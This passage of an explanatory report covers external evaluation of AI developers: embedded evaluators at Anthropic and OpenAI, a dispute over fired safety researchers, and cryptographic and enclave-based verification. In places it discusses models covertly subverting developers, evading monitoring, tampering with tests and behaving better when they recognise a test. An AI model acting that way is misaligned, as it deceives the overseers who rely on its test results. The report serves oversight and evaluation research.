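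- **Third tier.** Evaluators have access similar to an employee's, with publication rights much like those of the second tier. METR is in this tier.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. To prevent leaks, the six cannot share this work even with METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

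Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the internal design of the models) from METR. It withholds the architecture because METR's staff may also work for other companies. But a new design could affect how much of a model's reasoning people can read, and METR relies on that reasoning to look for hidden aims. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

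SecureBio has the weakest publication rights and one of the most sensitive subjects. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, which disclosed the eleven-month lapse in the company's filters. Anthropic can withhold approval to publish the review, but SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review.

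In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The planned work covers model evaluations, simulated attacks and checks on whether models behave as intended. The two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic said in October that all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited rights.

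### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI agrees on a scope with each assessor and grants the access it considers necessary for that scope. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and OpenAI intends them to complement its safety cases.

Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion, and whether OpenAI would notice. It will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess.

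METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can test saved versions of the model, read transcripts and examine monitoring records. OpenAI has acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but haven't settled its scope.

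Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with access to selected models, test results and safety case documents. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A second assessment of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would add information about how test results influence decisions to release a model. Goodfire will study models' internal signals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, and will publish some of its findings.

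### When an employee's word needs the company's confirmation

Apollo cannot publish a claim based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless it can establish the claim independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal written confirmation that the claim is true. If OpenAI refuses to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring program was switched off for a week during training. If the program's logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If the logs are missing, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account, and can publish it only if OpenAI does. If OpenAI declines, readers learn only that the company refused to confirm something and which conclusions this weakens.

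The rule is sensible because employees can be wrong about events outside their own team, and an evaluator that publishes a false rumour harms the company and its own reputation. A formal attestation is also stronger evidence than an employee's recollection, because the company is accountable for it.

But the rule gives the company a say over the kind of evidence it is least likely to volunteer. A refusal should lower readers' trust in the company, just as withholding a test score should, but only if they notice it and can guess how serious the matter is. OpenAI might also refuse for innocent reasons, perhaps because it can't confirm the fact either. And if only two or three people knew about the gap in monitoring, Apollo's request could reveal who had talked. An evaluator could reduce that danger by asking for attestations in batches that include several routine facts along with the sensitive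 one.

### The arrangements compared

The table sets out the terms that Reuters, Clubic and thezvi reported. A dash marks a term for which they gave no details.

| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Staff and duration | Right to publish | Permitted redactions | Funding and business ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to an employee's, without customer data, privileged information or architecture | Six people | Yes, with no company veto | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR can challenge | Takes no fee but accepts free model access |
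| Faculty at Anthropic | Model tests, simulated attacks and alignment checks | Still under negotiation in October | – | Still under negotiation in October | – | Part of Accenture, a consultancy |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August Risk Report | Limited | – | Needs Anthropic's approval | Approval right covers the whole text | Nonprofit |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Covert action by models, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Six people for four months | Two reports | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | – |
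| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | – | – | Confidential information, under OpenAI's standard practice | Takes no fee but accepts free model access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results, safety case documents and staff | Six weeks, with about eight more planned | Yes, except results on internal-only models | Confidential information, under OpenAI's standard practice | – |
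| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internals during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software | – | Some findings | Confidential information, under OpenAI's standard practice | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of the seven on paper, mainly because its scope includes the company's practices. None of OpenAI's four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures. Under the present scopes, an official could learn from METR's work whether Anthropic staff overrode a release rule, but could not learn the same about OpenAI from any of its assessors.

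METR's November work on Anthropic, described earlier, shows the limits of even these terms, because METR could publish its disagreement with the company but not most of its best evidence. Apollo's four months will run until about mid-March 2027, so its reports are unlikely before then.

### Who pays the evaluators

Most of the evaluation groups are nonprofits, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) found that nobody had settled how to fund their new role. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money" and that evaluators need a viable business model.

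METR is better placed than most evaluators. It said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR's *Featured Research* says that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and tokens. Its finances could therefore withstand losing any one company's goodwill. The six people at Anthropic would still lose their desks and their view of its systems if the company ended the arrangement.

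That dependence is hard to remove through funding alone, because Anthropic and OpenAI still choose which evaluators get access. The Gujarat trial, by contrast, changed both who paid the auditors and who chose them. Rumman Chowdhury, who was a US science envoy for AI under the Biden administration and runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

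Accenture's ownership of Faculty raises a different problem. According to Clubic, Anthropic requires evaluators to own no stake in the company and to have no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture helps large businesses adopt AI, so good relations with the makers of leading models may be worth more to it than any evaluation contract. That could give it a reason to avoid a damaging report, even if Faculty's staff are scrupulous. The same concern led regulators in many countries to limit the consulting work that accounting firms can do for companies they audit. Before relying on Faculty's findings, an official should ask what Accenture earns from services built on Claude and whether anyone at Accenture outside Faculty can read draft reports.

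thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay separate. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is still not an audit, because the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thought the arrangement looked much like contract work.

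### Are the teams large enough?

Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He said that banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, and that six people who read Anthropic's internal documents while designing their own tests would spend most of their time keeping up. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week, because companies rarely volunteer for this kind of oversight.

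The bank comparison has another weakness, which is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect.

The Hugging Face inquiry supports Krell, because three people faced more transcripts than they could have read. But small teams have found serious faults when they had a narrow task. METR lists two tests of companies' systems for monitoring their own agents. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's. Both tests revealed several new vulnerabilities, although OpenAI redacted some of the findings from the second.

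Six evaluators can show that a company has a problem, but they are too few to show that it has none. If METR's team reports nothing wrong with some part of Anthropic, readers need to know whether the team looked there. A list of the systems, records and teams that the evaluators examined, with the time spent on each, would help more than a general statement that they had employee-level access.

### Are the scopes what the companies promised?

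thezvi welcomed OpenAI's agreements, since nobody had forced the company to sign them, but argued that they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the earlier pledge. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom thezvi quotes, called the work with METR extremely narrow but the collaborations reasonable as a first step.

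Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that shortly before he left the company, he watched outside auditors negotiate with it for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why the negotiations were happening at all, since Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

A narrow scope lets a small team finish and makes clear to readers exactly what the team examined. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that extending an evaluation from one model to a system of many agents adds many more sources of variation in the results. Apollo's four claims are specific enough that its reports could show one to be false, which is harder with a general statement about a company's culture.

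A company that defines the scope can leave out whatever worries it most. With employee-level access, an evaluator who hears about a problem can follow it into another team's records. Under OpenAI's agreements, the evaluator would have to ask for a wider scope, which would tell the company what the evaluator had heard. OpenAI says it is sharing its protocols partly to advance discussion of norms that are not yet standardised, so it may loosen the protocols, and the broader monitoring assessment with METR will show whether it does.

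### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In late September, OpenAI's security staff asked Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety and alignment researchers, to unlock their personal phones. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal design to an outside safety researcher. Security staff found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with that person to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

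KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the fired employees had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

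Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three set out their concerns in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models.

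OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also agreed with the letter that monitoring models is important and repeated that OpenAI would embed outside assessors. OpenAI has not said what information it believes the three mishandled, and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

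The two sides agree that the researchers' contact with outsiders led to the dismissals. They disagree about whether the researchers broke a legitimate rule and whether that was the real reason they were fired. The disappearing messages don't settle the dispute, because people use them for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks, and deleted chats can't be used to clear the researchers. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi wrote that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but that the company might have been justified. OpenAI could help resolve the question by letting an independent lawyer read the investigation file and publish a conclusion that leaves out the secrets.

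Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR was one of the four assessors OpenAI signed up in November. The dismissals may have a longer-lasting effect on the remaining staff. In a post that CNBC quoted, Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. He has an interest in the dispute, but their fear would be reasonable whatever the company's motive, because OpenAI has not publicly explained what the three did wrong.

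Embedded evaluators depend on staff who will talk to them. In the earlier interview example, if fear halved the number of people willing to talk, the chance that ten interviews would expose a problem would fall from 65% to 40%. A company can reduce that fear by listing in advance what employees may tell an evaluator and through which channels, and by promising in the evaluator's contract not to punish anyone who keeps to the list. If the company then dismissed a researcher over a message to the evaluator, the two sides could argue about whether the message broke a written rule, and the evaluator could give evidence.

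## Checking claims without revealing trade secrets

Embedded evaluators usually learn more than they can publish, so officials have to take part of their work on trust. Techniques from cryptography and chip design can reduce the need for that trust by letting a developer prove a specific fact about a model, such as its score on a test, without showing anyone the model. In August 2026 Google announced that outside groups had tested one of its commercial models this way.

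### Secrets on both sides

Evaluators have secrets too, especially their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls the resulting conflict a problem of mutual privacy, in which each side needs information that the other wants to hide.

Developers mainly want to protect four things:

- **Weights.** Training a leading model costs at least tens of millions of dollars, and a thief who copies the weights gets the result for nothing.
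- **Architecture and training methods.** Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A leaked method could therefore save a rival a lot of money.
- **Training and customer data.** Some of it is personal, and privacy law may forbid the developer to share it.
- **Safeguards.** Attackers could use the details to get around them.

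An evaluator may need several of these. Without the training data, for example, it may be unable to tell whether a model solved a problem or memorized the answer.

Test questions lose their value once a developer has seen them, because a model trained on them scores better without improving at anything else. Evaluators may also have to hide how they grade. For example, a developer who knows that an evaluator measures only the share of dangerous requests a filter blocks can score 100% by blocking every request. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and ran their pollution controls properly only during the test.

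Evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's own servers, which could record them. Some developers offer not to keep this data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. Because of the risk of recording, the creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested commercial models on "semi-private" questions and held back their most secret ones.

Secrecy can also make an evaluation worse. After reading a report by METR's predecessor, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access would bring many of the same benefits and keep the evaluator independent, even if the evaluator sometimes had to rediscover what the developer already knew.

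### METR's security incidents

Developers have reason to worry about what evaluators might leak. METR (2026) described how it protects the models that companies lend it. Staff refer to each model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes.

In August METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In one, in March, a researcher put an AI agent on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. An AI had written most of the app, and a flaw in it disabled the login without warning. An attacker found the server and asked the agent for the key that gave it access to a company's models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of free credit. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use huge amounts of computing power and it wasn't paying the bill. The key worked only for public models.

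In May, hackers used AI agents to probe METR's systems, possibly hoping to reach unreleased models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database should have contained only data from public models, but it also held some output from sensitive ones. The hackers tried the exposed page in passing, and METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw. An independent security researcher found it and reported it.

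As far as METR knows, no secrets leaked in either incident. This is METR's own account, and it made minor wording changes after showing the post to several AI companies. But METR called both incidents near-misses, and it is one of the best-funded evaluators. A smaller group might protect a developer's model less well, so developers and evaluators both benefit from methods that give evaluators fewer secrets to protect.

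### Controlled remote access

The simplest method is to keep the model where it is and let the evaluator run approved programs on it. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, rehearsed this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*.

Each organisation first supplied a fake version of its secret, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test program using the fakes. Both organisations read the program and the rules for its inputs and outputs, and signed their approval. The program ran on the real model and questions only after that, and only the authorised researcher received the result.

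The run took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and computing the answers took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The test set had only five questions, so a full evaluation with lawyers involved would probably take far longer to approve.

If the developer must approve the evaluator's program, it can reject one that copies the weights. But the developer then learns how the evaluator tests, which Bucknall and colleagues consider a serious weakness of such systems. If the program runs on the developer's ordinary machines, the evaluator also has to trust that the developer used the right model and did not alter the score.

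### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one number in a model's weights gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from the fingerprint or to make a second file that matches it.

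A developer that publishes a fingerprint of its model file commits itself to that exact file without revealing it. If the developer later swaps the model, anyone who can compute the new model's fingerprint will see that it doesn't match the published one.

Short messages need an extra step because rivals can guess them. Suppose a developer wants to commit to a forecast that its next model will solve 60% of a set of tasks. If it publishes only the fingerprint of "60%", a rival can compute the fingerprint of every percentage from 0 to 100 and find the match. To prevent this, the developer can add a long random string to the forecast before computing the fingerprint, then reveal both later. This method would make it easier for Anthropic to follow METR's advice to make more predictions about its models, because the company could publicly record when it made a forecast without showing the forecast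 to competitors.

A fingerprint does not show how a model behaves. It also does not show which model someone tested, unless a trustworthy party computes the fingerprint during the test. That party would need the weights, which the developer does not want to share.

### Secure enclaves and hardware attestation

A secure enclave is a sealed environment inside a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The chip also contains a secret key that it uses to sign a record of the software the enclave has loaded. This signed record is called a hardware attestation, and anyone can check the signature using a public key from the manufacturer. A hardware attestation relies on the chip rather than on the developer's word, unlike company attestations such as the ones Apollo can request from OpenAI.

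Suppose a ministry wants to know how often a coding agent tampers with tests, and an evaluator has written 1,000 secret programming tasks to find out. The following procedure adapts a design from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025).

1. The developer publishes the fingerprint of its model, which begins 7c1e. The evaluator shows the ministry its tasks and grading program and publishes their fingerprint, which begins a93f.
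2. An enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect. It creates a public key for locking files and a private key for unlocking them, which never leaves the enclave. The chip signs a record of the software and the public key.
3. The developer and the evaluator check the signature and make sure that the software is the version they agreed on. Each then locks its files with the public key and sends them.
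4. The enclave unlocks the files, computes their fingerprints and runs the tasks. The grading program reduces the results to one figure, which is that the agent tampered with tests in 4 of the 1,000 tasks.
5. The chip signs a certificate that links model 7c1e, test a93f and the result, and the enclave sends it to a public log.
6. The ministry checks the signature and compares both fingerprints with the published ones.

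The developer never sees the tasks, and the evaluator and the ministry never see the weights. If the chip works as intended, the developer cannot inflate the score and the evaluator cannot misreport it.

### What the certificate leaves open

The certificate proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. If the agent fails 4 of 1,000 tasks, that supports a claim that its true failure rate on similar tasks is below about 0.9%, by the same arithmetic as for the clean runs earlier.

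The test may still fail to measure alignment. Keeping the tasks secret stops the developer from training on them, but the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing a badly designed task or a grader that misses tampering. In this example the ministry has read the tasks, but where officials lack the expertise to judge them, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could approve evaluators instead.

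The certificate also does not show that customers get the model that passed. Schnabl and colleagues address this by having the developer serve its product from an enclave, which will not start if the model's fingerprint differs from the tested one, and by attaching a certificate to each answer. Customers have no such assurance if the developer serves the model from ordinary machines. Even if the model matches, the product may behave differently from what was tested if it adds other instructions or filters, or sends some requests to another model, as Anthropic does with most cybersecurity requests. The fingerprint should therefore cover the whole system that customers use, and every update would require another test.

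A dishonest developer could also submit ten versions of its model and advertise only the best result. The public log prevents this only if it records every run, including those with poor results.

Finally, everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same test on several manufacturers' chips, so that each reader can choose which certificate to believe. But a single broken enclave would then be enough to leak the model or the test.

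### How far enclaves have got

Schnabl and colleagues built their system on Amazon's enclaves, which at the time ran on ordinary processors (CPUs) rather than the graphics chips (GPUs) normally used for AI. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers). To fit it into memory, they compressed it to 4 bits per parameter. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

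The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for a less compressed version of the same model on a GPU. At the enclave's speed, 1,000 tasks with 2,000 tokens of output each would take almost 13 days, compared with under three hours on the GPU. The paper's detailed prices imply that the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU, or $5.80 against $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. The introduction gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times the GPU's, but that figure is for a CPU without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using GPUs with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

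Compression also made the model less accurate, with 51.4% of general knowledge questions answered correctly, against 58.9% for the GPU version. The share of toxic answers hardly changed, at 2.4% and 2.6%, or about 12 and 13 answers out of 500. A certificate can prove that the developer made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

GPU enclaves are much faster. Trask and colleagues, who used one in their 2024 rehearsal, cite a slowdown of less than 5%. But their model was GPT-2, which is old and freely available, and the researcher could see its full architecture. They also warned that when a large model runs on many chips, the timing of traffic between the chips might leak information about the model.

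The 2026 pilot used real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a Gemini Flash Lite model in an enclave. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, first tested the model with unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own questions. Neither tester could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), describes the pilot as probably the first to use enclaves to protect one organisation's proprietary model and another's secret benchmark at the same time.

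The pilot shows that a large company's lawyers and security staff can accept such an arrangement, which was previously in doubt. It tested one of Google's lightweight models rather than its most capable, and used prompts rather than long tasks with tools. The enclave was in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied partly on technology from the company they were testing. A future test could avoid this by using another company's cloud.

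Governments are preparing to do more of this. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on private evaluations to inform voluntary standards. The work involves NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (ExecutiveGov, *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*), which has since become CAISSI. Britain's technology ministry, AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre have started a joint research programme on protecting model weights (UK government, *Secure AI infrastructure*). *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, draws on discussions with 39 experts, including some from the leading developers.

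The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks enclaves can already verify computations that are not very sensitive, at a limited scale. For extremely sensitive computations, it expects that building a system secure enough for states may take a few years of intense effort.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the secret numbers involved. It runs the computation on its own machines and produces a small file that others can check, so nobody has to trust a chip.

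To make the proof, software breaks the computation into simple equations. For example, to prove that 17 divided by 5, rounded down, is 3, it shows that 17 = 5 × 3 + 2 and that the remainder, 2, is at least 0 and less than 5. The software then combines the equations into polynomials and tests them at a random point. Two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points, so a false computation will almost certainly fail this test. This makes a proof quick to check, but producing one is slow because a neural network needs an enormous number of equations.

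*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used zero-knowledge proofs to certify test results. Its language model had 250,000 parameters, compared with eight billion for the model Schnabl and colleagues tested. Proving the computation for one token took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte file. Checking the proof took 2.7 seconds. A 100-token answer would need 100 proofs, or about 77 hours of computing, though a developer could make them in parallel.

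South and colleagues suggest spreading out the work of proving answers. The developer answers customers immediately and proves an answer only when someone challenges it. Suppose a developer secretly uses a different model for 5% of its answers. An inspector who challenges 100 answers at random has a better than 99% chance of catching at least one substitution. If the developer substitutes only 1% of answers, the chance falls to 63%. The developer must not know in advance which answers the inspector will choose. Small random variations in a model's output can also complicate the comparison.

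A proof can also cover training. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), the developer publishes fingerprints of its training data and final weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. An outsider can then ask, for example, whether the data include a certain copyrighted picture, and receive an answer with another proof.

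The experiments used small image classifiers and a film recommendation system. The headline costs of $10 for auditing the recommender and $108 for an image classifier cover only answering the outsider's question. Another audit required proving the recommender's training twice and cost $8,456, so one proof of training costs roughly $4,200. The paper compares this with the far larger $13 million that a large US company pays on average for a financial audit, but the recommender is also far smaller than a large company.

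Both projects keep the weights secret but reveal the general architecture. The proof of training also does not protect against poisoned data. If someone has planted examples that teach a model to misbehave, the proof will correctly show that the developer trained the model on them.

Two years later, the computation required was still the main obstacle. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters as "computationally prohibitive". *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends proofs for occasional audits in which the parties trust only mathematics, and enclaves when they are willing to trust the hardware.

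| Method | Whom or what an official has to trust | Demonstrated on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled remote access alone | The developer's machines and staff | Rehearsed with GPT-2, in combination with an enclave | Mostly the time people need to approve each program |
| Hash commitment | Whoever computes the fingerprint | Any file | Negligible |
| Secure enclave | The manufacturer of the chip | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Under 5% of speed on a GPU, by the estimate Trask and colleagues cite |
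| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result | Mathematics and the proof software | A language model with 250,000 parameters | About 46 minutes per token |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Mathematics and the proof software | Small image and recommendation models | Roughly $4,200 for a recommender |

### Claims about results, practice and effort

These methods are best suited to claims about test results, because a test score is the output of a computation. An official can confirm that a model tampered with tests in 4 of 1,000 tasks without trusting the developer or the evaluator to report the number accurately.

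Certificates and proofs can confirm some claims about a developer's practice. A dated certificate in a public log shows that a test took place before the model's release. If a developer served its agent from an enclave, a certificate could also show that a monitoring program was running alongside the agent. In principle, a proof of training could verify that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception, which is one of the assurances METR asked Anthropic for. So far, researchers have produced such proofs only for models far smaller than Claude. None of these methods would reveal that a manager overrode a release rule in a meeting, because that decision involves no computation to certify.

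Claims about effort are even harder to check. In theory, chips could sign a record of how long they spent on each program, and a developer could prove the total without naming the programs. This would have made OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power for alignment easier to check, but only if the records covered every chip the company had. Otherwise, a million proven chip-hours of alignment work could be 20% of a developer's computing power or 1%. Someone would also need to read the programs, or trust the developer's labels, to tell which ones were alignment work.

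### Publishing a measurement without the model

A developer can also publish a figure that it normally keeps secret. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did this on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

The measure is log-perplexity. As a model reads a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models below 0.8. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token has risen from about 37% to more than 45%.

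Pachocki wrote that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were more urgent. The release therefore puts OpenAI at some disadvantage, though it also makes the company look good by showing that its models are improving quickly. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour better.

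Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's pretraining metrics because nobody else has the unreleased models or the code sample used to test them. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI took this fixed sample from its own code and kept it out of the models' training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. Thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

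Perplexity also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, although it came almost three years later and was far more capable. Perplexity measures capability rather than alignment, so a model that predicts code well may still delete tests.

Log-perplexity is also hard to compare across companies, because each divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character text equally well, with a total penalty of 250. If one divides the text into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.0. If the other divides it into 200, its log-perplexity is 1.25, and it looks worse. Dividing the penalty by the number of characters instead would give 0.25 for both.

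International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal did not specify the safety milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. An enclave could solve part of this problem by letting an outside body choose a secret text, run every company's model on it and publish a signed score per character, without the companies showing one another their models. The companies would still have to agree on what kind of text to use, because a model trained mostly on code would have an advantage on code.

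## Standards and laws that set what counts as proof

A sealed enclave can certify that a coding agent tampered with tests in 4 of 1,000 tasks, but someone still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. A standard defines a passing result before the test, along with the question the assessor has to answer and how much the assessor must be able to see.

Suppose a ministry's standard requires an assessor to measure how often an agent tampers with tests, choosing tasks like the ministry's own work and reading the transcripts. If the agent passes whenever its measured rate is below 0.5%, it passes with 4 cases of tampering in 1,000 runs. If the assessor must be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%, the agent fails with the same result, because the true rate could be as high as about 0.9%. Unless the standard states which rule applies, the developer can choose the one that suits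 it after seeing the result.

A law can penalize developers for skipping a test or misreporting its results. Lawmakers have set penalties faster than researchers have developed standards, especially for alignment.

### Four levels of assurance

An "audit" can mean three weeks of queries or several years inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. At each higher level, the auditor spends more time, sees more and takes less on trust.

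| Level | Time | Access | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in policies | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
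| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, decision records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice, and selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
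| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

After three weeks of querying a model, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might report repeating the company's own tests and confirming that the company followed its release procedure for that model.

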